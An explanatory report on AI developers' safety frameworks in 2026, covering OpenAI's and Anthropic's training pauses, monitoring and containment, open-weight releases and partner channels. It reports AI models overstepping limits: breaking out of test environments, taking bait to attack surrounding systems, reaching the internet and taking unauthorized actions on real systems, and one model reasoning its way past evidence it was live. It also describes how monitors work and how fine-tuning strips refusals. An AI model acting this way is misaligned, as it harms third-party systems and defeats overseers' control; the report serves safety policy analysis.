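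On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run and a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI announced the rewrite of the framework on the same day. It said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and brings monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It also wanted the framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate. OpenAI thus came close to admitting that a framework organized around ability and deployment did not cover the setting in which the July incident took place.

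OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had already achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

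In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It considered two routes to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, and said the risk of unauthorized actions applied during internal development as well as after release.

Part of the evidence came from a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and, as bait, opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests. Astra never did, though a model that recognizes bait may behave better than it would elsewhere.

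### Whether OpenAI kept to version 2

OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before confirming Astra's rating. It confirmed the rating while version 2 was still in force, so it was writing the rules for Critical models after it already had such a model.

The halt is harder to judge, partly because the two-week pause may not have been the halt that the framework required. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause. If it was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, as its wording suggests, it must have begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI also said that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. On 18 August, however, it attributed the slowdown to both the incident and its conclusion about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct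 reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The Critical clause more plausibly explains the selective pause that began on 7 August. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would "slow down development" of Astra, as the framework required. But on a literal reading, the pause was too small, because the clause calls for a "halt" to further development and makes no exception for work that meets new security requirements.

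OpenAI has a reasonable defense. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until September. Stopping all work on Astra would also have stopped the tests that settled the question, as well as the safety and alignment work, which OpenAI moved to its new environments first. If the requirements it announced on 7 August already amounted to a Critical standard, any work that met them could resume.

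That last argument is the weakest. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, so the standard may still have been incomplete on 7 August. OpenAI also did not publish those requirements in its framework as a Critical standard, which outsiders could have compared with the work that continued. The new requirements were in place by the time OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August.

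OpenAI therefore followed the purpose of the clause better than its wording. It gave up time and computing power to protect a model in development, which version 2 was meant to ensure. But it decided as it went along what work to stop, and a rule written in advance is supposed to prevent that.

Outside opinion was divided on a similar point. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing means allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The two views are compatible, but Toner's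 depends on someone having set the standards beforehand, and Version 2 had left the Critical ones blank.

### The September pause and safety cases for training

OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that the pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and lasted until 1 October, while OpenAI investigated and closed the gap.

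The monitors caught the attempt this time, and OpenAI acted even though it didn't describe the attempt as reaching anyone else's systems. The trigger was also new, because OpenAI stopped over something a model had done. Version 2 of its framework makes a halt depend on what a model is able to do, but a model's capability rating doesn't determine how it behaves. The framework had no rule for a model rated below Critical that misbehaves in training, so OpenAI had to improvise one.

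During this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The ideal is a safety case like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that an argument about an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one about an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

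A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release, because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can test the latest checkpoint, but further training is meant to make the model more capable. They therefore have to explain why their precautions will still work after that change, or say when someone will check again.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) summarized the operational guidelines:

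- Several senior managers review each safety case, such as a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them should be able to veto the run.
- The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.
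- The company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model.

Under the guidelines, a single reviewer could stop a run, whereas version 2 lets OpenAI's leadership decide without its Safety Advisory Group. All the reviewers would still work for the company, and some would probably be responsible for the research they were judging, which may be why the guidelines make safety part of their performance reviews.

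The tracing rule covers effects that remain after a model is paused. Suppose OpenAI discovers that a model has learned to cheat on its tasks, after already using it to write training examples for a second model and to grade the work of a third. Stopping the first model would not remove what the other two had learned from it, so OpenAI would need to find those uses and undo their effects.

IT之家 reported that OpenAI had begun applying the guidelines and expected to revise them. OpenAI called them early guidelines and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

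### The November policy

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its policy for research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes reported that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

Under these stages, a new model would train during research without live internet access, while teams of OpenAI's models test the environment by trying to break out of it. Before employees outside research can use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use the model with access to the internet and company systems. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties also test OpenAI's most capable models.

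The main addition to version 2 is the review between research and staff use. Because that review comes after research, safety during research depends on containment, monitoring and the new safety documentation.

OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in steps:

| Period | What OpenAI monitored | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July incident | Mainly internal deployments of frontier models and frontier RL runs, but not all training and other runs that used tools | Checks after the fact on internal coding agents |
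| From August | All RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; every use of Astra with tools | An alert within 30 minutes as the aim; a pause if staff can't dismiss a top-priority alert in another 30 |
| By November | All activity by frontier research models, all internal uses with tools and most other uses, internal and external | An automatic pause if a research model reaches the internet; output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job |

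As the first row shows, OpenAI monitored its models, but the July incident went unmonitored because the company had concentrated on what it considered its highest-risk work and had underestimated the prototype. Under the August rule, someone must still judge whether a new model is at least as capable as Sol, but no longer has to judge separately how risky each run is.

Monitoring takes computing power, which is one reason for a company to be selective about what it monitors. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and said the figure varied substantially between workloads. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the company-wide share because the estimate covers only monitored work. If that work used half of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

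According to EconoTimes, OpenAI did not claim that its closed environments were impossible to breach. The company also said it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised new framework by early December 2026, and the November policy is not that framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November, including a system card and an update to its rules for model behavior, but no Preparedness Framework. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry, and Critical for cybersecurity. Those are the categories and levels of version 2. GPT-6.2 Sol was also Critical for cybersecurity, so at least two OpenAI models had now reached the level that the company had expected to plan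 for in advance.

OpenAI currently rates its models under one document and sets out most of its safeguards for training in others. In its May 2026 companion document on its legal duties, OpenAI wrote that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. This wording permits an assessment during training but doesn't require one.

### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

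OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that the review had found unauthorized access to real systems by some of Anthropic's most powerful models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, during tests before deployment.

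Anthropic first disclosed three incidents. A larger review, which also covered RL and other activity, found four in total and nothing else as severe. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access, and Anthropic then had Claude examine them. Using Claude to check for misbehavior by Claude is a weakness, though people could hardly have read that many transcripts.

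All four incidents took place in tests that one outside partner had built. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models had it because of a mistake in the setup.

The cause therefore differed from OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models were in an environment that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's got out of one that was meant to be closed. Although a model that attacks what it believes is a simulated company is arguably doing what its testers asked, Nolan reported that Anthropic also saw "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which kept believing it was in a simulation after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet. The same model took unauthorized actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

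Anthropic also responded with pauses. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own evaluations, and paused higher-risk RL environments for those models for several weeks. By 1 September, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

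Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that Claude had never broken out of a test environment that ran on the company's in-house containment tools. Claude had exploited mistakes in how staff set some of them up, but had not compromised anything outside. That is better than OpenAI's record in July, but it also means that Anthropic's containment had depended partly on staff and partners not making serious mistakes.

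No threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy triggered these pauses, and the policy requires no particular safeguards for a model in training. According to Axios, Anthropic had previously argued that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The incidents showed a reason to pause that did not depend on capability thresholds, because one wrong network setting was enough to turn a routine test into an attack on a real system.

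## Releasing model weights for anyone to download

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and train it further. The term is narrower than "open source" because the developer may keep its training data and code private. Such a release is deliberate, unlike the Hugging Face incident, in which models got out of OpenAI's test environment against the company's wishes.

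Model weight files can be small enough to handle easily. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

### What the developer can no longer do

Most of the API controls disappear once people have the weights. Conversations take place on the user's machine, so the developer has no logs to search and no accounts to ban. If the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and a person who has found a jailbreak has a strong reason to keep the old one. Deleting the files from the developer's own website doesn't remove the copies that other people have made.

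A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them. When OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability.

OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model in July 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*). His colleague Aidan Clark made the same point, writing that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

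Because a release can't be undone, the developer also has to allow for tools that don't exist yet, which makes the decision harder. If better scaffolding turns a hosted model into a capable hacker, its developer can test it again and add safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer can't act on the results of new tests. But the weights don't improve, so a released model adds less and less to the danger as better open models appear.

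Companies that deploy an open model can restore some controls. A cloud company that hosts one can filter its own traffic, for example, and OpenAI warns businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its API. These measures help with careless or impulsive users, but someone planning serious harm can download the weights and avoid them.

### From what the model does to what others could make of it

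Refusals can hide what any model can do, but this matters more for an open model because anyone can remove the refusals. On one set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Only the higher score reflects what a determined misuser could get from the model.

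To judge what an adversary could turn the model into, the developer has to assume how capable that adversary is. A teenager with a gaming computer can remove refusals, a well-funded group can do months of further training, and a government could probably train its own model. Any claim that an open model is safe depends on which of these adversaries the developer assumed.

Developers had often released open weights without testing the effects of malicious fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticized recent open releases for estimating harm from how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi wrote that developers had historically ignored malicious fine-tuning.

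### When OpenAI announced its open model

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which includes a clause on released weights, on 15 April 2025. It released gpt-oss almost four months later, on 5 August.

But OpenAI published the rule after it had decided to build an open-weight model. In January 2025, after the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and confirmed that it was discussing a release of weights, as the blogger Simon Willison recorded. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) reported the plan on 31 March. Altman promised to evaluate the model under the Preparedness Framework and to do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its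 first open-weight model in years*. OpenAI published Version 2 of the framework 15 days later.

Whoever wrote the clause probably had this model in mind, but the idea was older. In an earlier comment to a US government agency, quoted in the model card, OpenAI had argued that testing an open model should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

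Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as harmful as possible, an approach Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of additional training on it.

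The researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. They made one version that no longer refused, one with further training in biology and web browsing, and one trained on 264 hacking puzzles. They did not try to improve the model's ability at AI research because it was far below the High threshold for self-improvement, and they thought extra training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

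They then compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the High threshold, to see where gpt-oss stood in relation to that threshold. They also compared them with the results of three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add anything to what people could already download.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against human experts |
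|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the approximate baseline (20%) |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
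| Professional-level hacking puzzles | About three points lower | No baseline |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without help | Both zero | No baseline |

The fine-tuning made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It made almost no difference in hacking, where the original model had never refused the tests and failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. More attempts would help an attacker, but reaching a 75% success rate would take an estimated 367 tries per puzzle. That many tries could be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

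The comparison with open models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one existing model came near it. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that had tested ChatGPT agent, found gpt-oss roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The researchers had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, as an adversary could have, so the comparison, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's lead.

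OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's best training tools. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release both models under a license with few restrictions.

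Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the true worst case could be worse than they estimated. Their training data was small, their scaffolding was basic, and they did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A group with better tools might get more out of the model later, and OpenAI could do nothing about it.

### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

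OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method. They made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It turned down these three:

- Apply stronger scaffolding, which runs many attempts and picks the best, across all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little gain from the rest.
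- Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same signal.
- Measure how far an open model could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its tests, most of which are harmless stand-ins, so the result would reveal little about truly malicious requests.

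The last reply makes a reasonable point about the tests, but it doesn't answer the question. Someone might use a closed model for everything it will help with and an open one for the rest, and could get further than either model's score suggests.

METR (2025) published its own account of the review. It had made 17 of the recommendations, and counted eight as implemented and one, a request for clear criteria for High capability, as partly addressed. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a "holistic process", then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share.

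The biology evidence is the weakest part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the case depended heavily on that one result. OpenAI strengthened the evidence by adding TroubleshootingBench, on which every model also fell short of the experts' standard. But outsiders still can't tell how close the fine-tuned gpt-oss came to the threshold, because they don't know where the threshold is.

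METR's role was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about drawing out or measuring dangerous abilities, and only if it could carry them out in 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to a confidential draft.

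OpenAI's threat model did not cover a malicious user who starts from weights that someone else has already improved. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes its improved weights. A malicious user who started from that version would need neither the money nor the expertise that OpenAI had assumed. Because people can build on each other's improvements to open weights, an adversary's own budget doesn't necessarily limit how capable a model they can obtain.

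OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* called the review process "a step forward in setting new safety standards for open-weight models." That is fair given what earlier releases had reported, but the tests covered only misuse. OpenAI built gpt-oss for agents, and it was easier to hijack than o4-mini, a comparable closed model. It resisted one kind of attack through user messages 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Developers who build on gpt-oss have to add their own safeguards to make up the difference.

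### The marginal risk argument

OpenAI's comparison with Chinese models depends on an idea called marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The argument for releasing a model on these grounds has four premises:

1. What matters is the difference a release makes, not everything that people could do with the model.
2. People who would misuse the model can already get another one that is about as capable.
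3. Models with similar scores on dangerous-capability tests are similarly useful for doing harm.
4. A developer can judge each release separately.

It follows that the release adds little risk, so modest benefits are enough to justify it.

It is reasonable to count only the difference a release makes, because removing a file from one website protects nobody if another website offers the same file. But that difference includes the effect on other developers. When a respected company publishes a model, the next company can cite it as a precedent and as a higher baseline for judging its own release.

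Whether people can already get an equally capable model depends on when the assessment is made. When SecureBio made its assessment, DeepSeek's model was the strongest open baseline, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's process, and OpenAI found that they had caught up. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen within weeks because two other companies had published their weights.

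It also matters which models count as substitutes. A closed model with the same ability is a poor substitute for an open one if it refuses harmful requests and its provider keeps logs and bans users. Wallace and colleagues still treat a version of o3 without refusals as a rough upper limit on what an adversary could get from closed models through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. That seems right for a skilled, patient adversary but less so for a novice, who is the main concern in biology.

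Models with similar scores may not be equally useful. The researchers note that they may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or run, and in how often they make things up. A model that fits on one graphics processor is easier to use in secret than one that needs a rack of them.

The most serious problem is the assumption that developers can judge each release separately. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test where 60 would mean real danger, and every developer releases only models that beat the best available one by four points or less. After five releases, the best open model could score 60, though no single release looked significant. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and want developers to consider absolute risk as well so that a series of small steps doesn't bring open models to High or Critical levels.

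For gpt-oss, OpenAI considered both absolute and marginal risk. The model had to stay below the High threshold after fine-tuning, and the comparison with other open models was an additional requirement. Such comparisons become dangerous when a developer uses them to justify releasing a model that has failed the absolute test.

### What the frameworks allow

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

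The last condition limits a race to the bottom, because two companies with the same rule can't each justify having weaker safeguards than the other. It also makes the clause hard to use for open weights. If a rival has published a dangerous model with no lasting safeguards, OpenAI could publish its own only with some protection that still works after download.

OpenAI also measures capability against a fixed baseline. Its High threshold in biology is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. New open models therefore don't move the threshold, although they can affect which safeguards OpenAI requires for models above it.

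Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models as part of its ordinary judgment of remaining risk, even after its own model reaches a critical level for misuse. If similar models have few safeguards, Google expects its own release to add little risk. That part of the framework does not require Google to stay ahead of other developers or to announce that it relied on the comparison.

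Google's security rule is looser still. It makes an exception for open releases whose benefits outweigh the risks, and it also lets Google accept security that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Read literally, this would require no security if one of those developers had published its weights. The security rule alone doesn't permit a release, because Google would still have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable. But few deployment safeguards still work once people can download the weights, so Google would probably base that finding on the similar models already available.

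Anthropic no longer has a clause on released weights. Meta, which made open releases its strategy, has the most detailed provisions.

### How Meta moved away from "uniquely enable"

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023 and published its *Frontier AI Framework* two years later. OpenAI partly credits that framework for the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track in version 2 of its own Preparedness Framework.

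Meta's definitions included marginal risk. Meta defined frontier AI as models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model that only matched them might not count. Its main test for a dangerous model was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's model arguably didn't meet that test.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this with version 2, titled *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now counts as frontier if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or if its training used at least 10^26 computing operations. The main standard is whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. For several scenarios, Meta judges this against what would be possible without frontier AI, so a model doesn't count as safer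 because rivals offer similar ones.

Meta also softened its response to dangerous results. The measure for a High-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a Critical one from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". The thresholds are more rigorous because they cover more models, but the required measures are less strict on paper. Whether this matters depends on what Meta accepts as a mitigation.

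For an open release, Meta assumes an adversary who can train the model further. It promises to do such training in the dangerous areas to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. It runs the same tests on models offered with a fine-tuning service. A model's risk rating also depends on the planned deployment, so a model that passes as a closed product could fail as a download.

The rules on mitigation fit open weights less well. Meta's example of an acceptable result for a biologically dangerous model is a safe answer to at least 80% of questions on a refusal test, and to at least 40% under adversarial attack. Those figures matter for a chat product but mean very little for a downloadable model, since OpenAI's researchers brought refusals close to zero through further training. Meta does require mitigations to withstand attacks that are realistic for the deployment, and by that standard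 it could not publish a High-risk model today unless the model's protections survived further training.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

One way researchers have tried to build such protections is to train the model so that later attempts to teach it dangerous skills fail or take more resources. Wallace and colleagues cite several attempts, including Tamirisa and colleagues' *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). But the defender has to anticipate the attack. Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to an attack can defeat a defense that had looked durable, so reported successes are easy to overestimate.

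The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the data used for its initial training. An attacker then has to teach the model the material instead of only removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtered models resisted a large amount of adversarial training on biological-threat text, but could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

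OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. The model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. The result suggests that partial filtering achieves little, but it doesn't refute the approach, because removing a subject entirely is a much stronger measure.

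Filtering is also less effective when an agent has tools, because it can look up what it hasn't learned. Web browsing accounted for much of the improvement in the fine-tuned biology model. Filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking too. The model's main weaknesses there were in planning and persistence, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at other tasks.

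For now, the main protection is that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and continued safe releases would probably need new methods. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had released the month before, already had a High rating in biology.

### The releases of 2026

Meta kept Muse Spark closed at first. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", its own assistant. According to Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026), the company planned in April to eventually offer open versions of its new models, after making sure that they added no new levels of safety risk.

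On 10 August Meta released the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer. It also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark in the coming weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the return to open weights as part of a contest with China. In an essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), he called for "removing the hurdles" that hold back American open models.

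Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers the three risk areas in the new framework and rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Under Meta's rules, a model with that rating needs no specific safeguards against catastrophe. If Meta treated Glimmer as frontier AI, the rating should be based on tests that included further training in the dangerous areas.

The existing report on Muse Spark would not be enough to cover its open version. Meta has to update a report promptly when a change in circumstances materially alters its risk assessment, and it gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example. The conclusion about Meta's assistant relied on Meta being able to monitor and correct the model, so the company would have to make the case again without those controls.

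Other developers published weights in late 2026 too, including Amazon with Ergo and the French company Mistral with Large 4. Amazon was one of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025. Its framework, first published that February, commits it not to deploy a model above its danger thresholds without appropriate safeguards. A downloadable model could meet that condition only if it stayed below the thresholds or had safeguards that kept working after release.

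Mistral was not among the twelve companies with frameworks, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Chinese developers' models still influenced what OpenAI, which had a framework, was willing to do. OpenAI's study compared gpt-oss with those models to estimate how much it would add to the danger.

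## Cloud marketplaces, government contracts and fine-tuning services

Many customers use a model through a channel that falls between the developer's own API and a public download. A cloud company may host the model and sell access to it. A defense ministry may run it on a network that the developer's staff can't enter, or a business may pay the developer to train a private copy on the business's data. In these third-party channels, the weights aren't released to the public, but another organization hosts the model, configures it or changes how it behaves.

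The risks of cloud marketplaces, government contracts and fine-tuning services are harder to judge than those of releasing weights for download, because the developer loses only some of its control. Some safeguards work as they do on the developer's API, others work only if a partner cooperates, and the developer may have agreed to waive a few.

### Four questions about control

Which safeguards still work depends partly on who runs the model, who sees the logs, who can change or waive the safeguards, and who can switch the model off. Whoever runs the model usually has a copy of the weights and has to protect it from theft. Whoever sees the logs can spot misuse. Fixing a problem once it is found requires the power to change the safeguards or switch the model off.

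The table shows the usual answers, though contracts differ.

| Channel | Who runs it | Who sees the logs | Who can change or waive safeguards | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company and customer; the developer only if the contract provides for it | The developer trains the refusals; the cloud company may run its own filters and relax them for some customers | The cloud company, for its customers; the developer, as far as its contract allows |
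| Classified government network | The government or a contractor with security clearance | The government, and any developer staff with clearance | The developer, through new versions; the government, for the systems around the model | The government |
| Customer with no data retention | Developer | The customer; the developer sees the text only in passing | Developer | Developer |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Developer | Developer | The customer's data changes the model; the developer controls the filters | Developer |

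In some marketplaces, the cloud company only handles billing and passes requests to the developer's computers, so the developer's ordinary controls still apply. When Google sells its own Gemini models through its own cloud, one company controls everything. The difficult case is when a cloud company runs another developer's model, as Amazon does with Claude.

Suppose a user of a cloud marketplace finds a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. On its own API, the developer could detect the conversation, ban the account and update its filter. On the marketplace, the cloud company has to notice the problem, recognize how serious it is and tell the developer, and doing so may conflict with its privacy promises to customers. The cloud company can ban the user only from its own service. The developer then has to get the updated filter onto every platform that hosts the model,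 and until then the user can try the same jailbreak on the others.

Cloud marketplaces aren't necessarily unsafe. A large cloud company has its own security staff and often knows its business customers better than the developer would, which helps with identity checks. The developer can also run its own filters on a partner's platform, as Anthropic was already doing with a classifier when it wrote the first version of its policy. But the two companies have to coordinate on work that one could do alone, and outsiders can't tell from a framework how well they coordinate.

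A customer with no data retention creates a narrower problem. A hospital or law firm, for example, may agree to terms under which the developer deletes each request after answering it. The developer still runs the model, and its live filters still scan the text, but it cannot review the text later.

That ability matters when someone splits up a harmful project. A user might ask 40 questions over two weeks, each of which could come from a chemistry student. A filter that scores one answer at a time may pass all 40, but a reviewer with the full history could recognize the project behind them. Many of the safeguards in the frameworks depend on such a history. Anthropic's 2025 policy lists log retention among the ways to fix jailbreaks quickly, monitor a deployed system and control trusted users. OpenAI includes monitoring of "aggregate usage patterns" among its safeguards against malicious users,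 and its suggested oversight of agents relies on a permanent log of their actions.

Anthropic has looked into this conflict between privacy and safety. In April 2026, it announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The announcement does not give the report's findings.

### What the frameworks require of partners

Anthropic used to have the most specific rules on partners. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, the company had to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standard even in "a third-party partner's environment that may have a different set of safeguards". This requirement applied to both deployment safeguards and security.

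For deployment, Anthropic would have had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent dangerous help from the model on the partner's platform, and that someone would promptly find and fix jailbreaks there. It would also have had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within acceptable risk. For security, it would have had to show that the partner could protect the weights from most attackers, because a thief could steal the partner's copy even if Anthropic's own was well guarded.

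These requirements took practical effect in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections. Anthropic removed them in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

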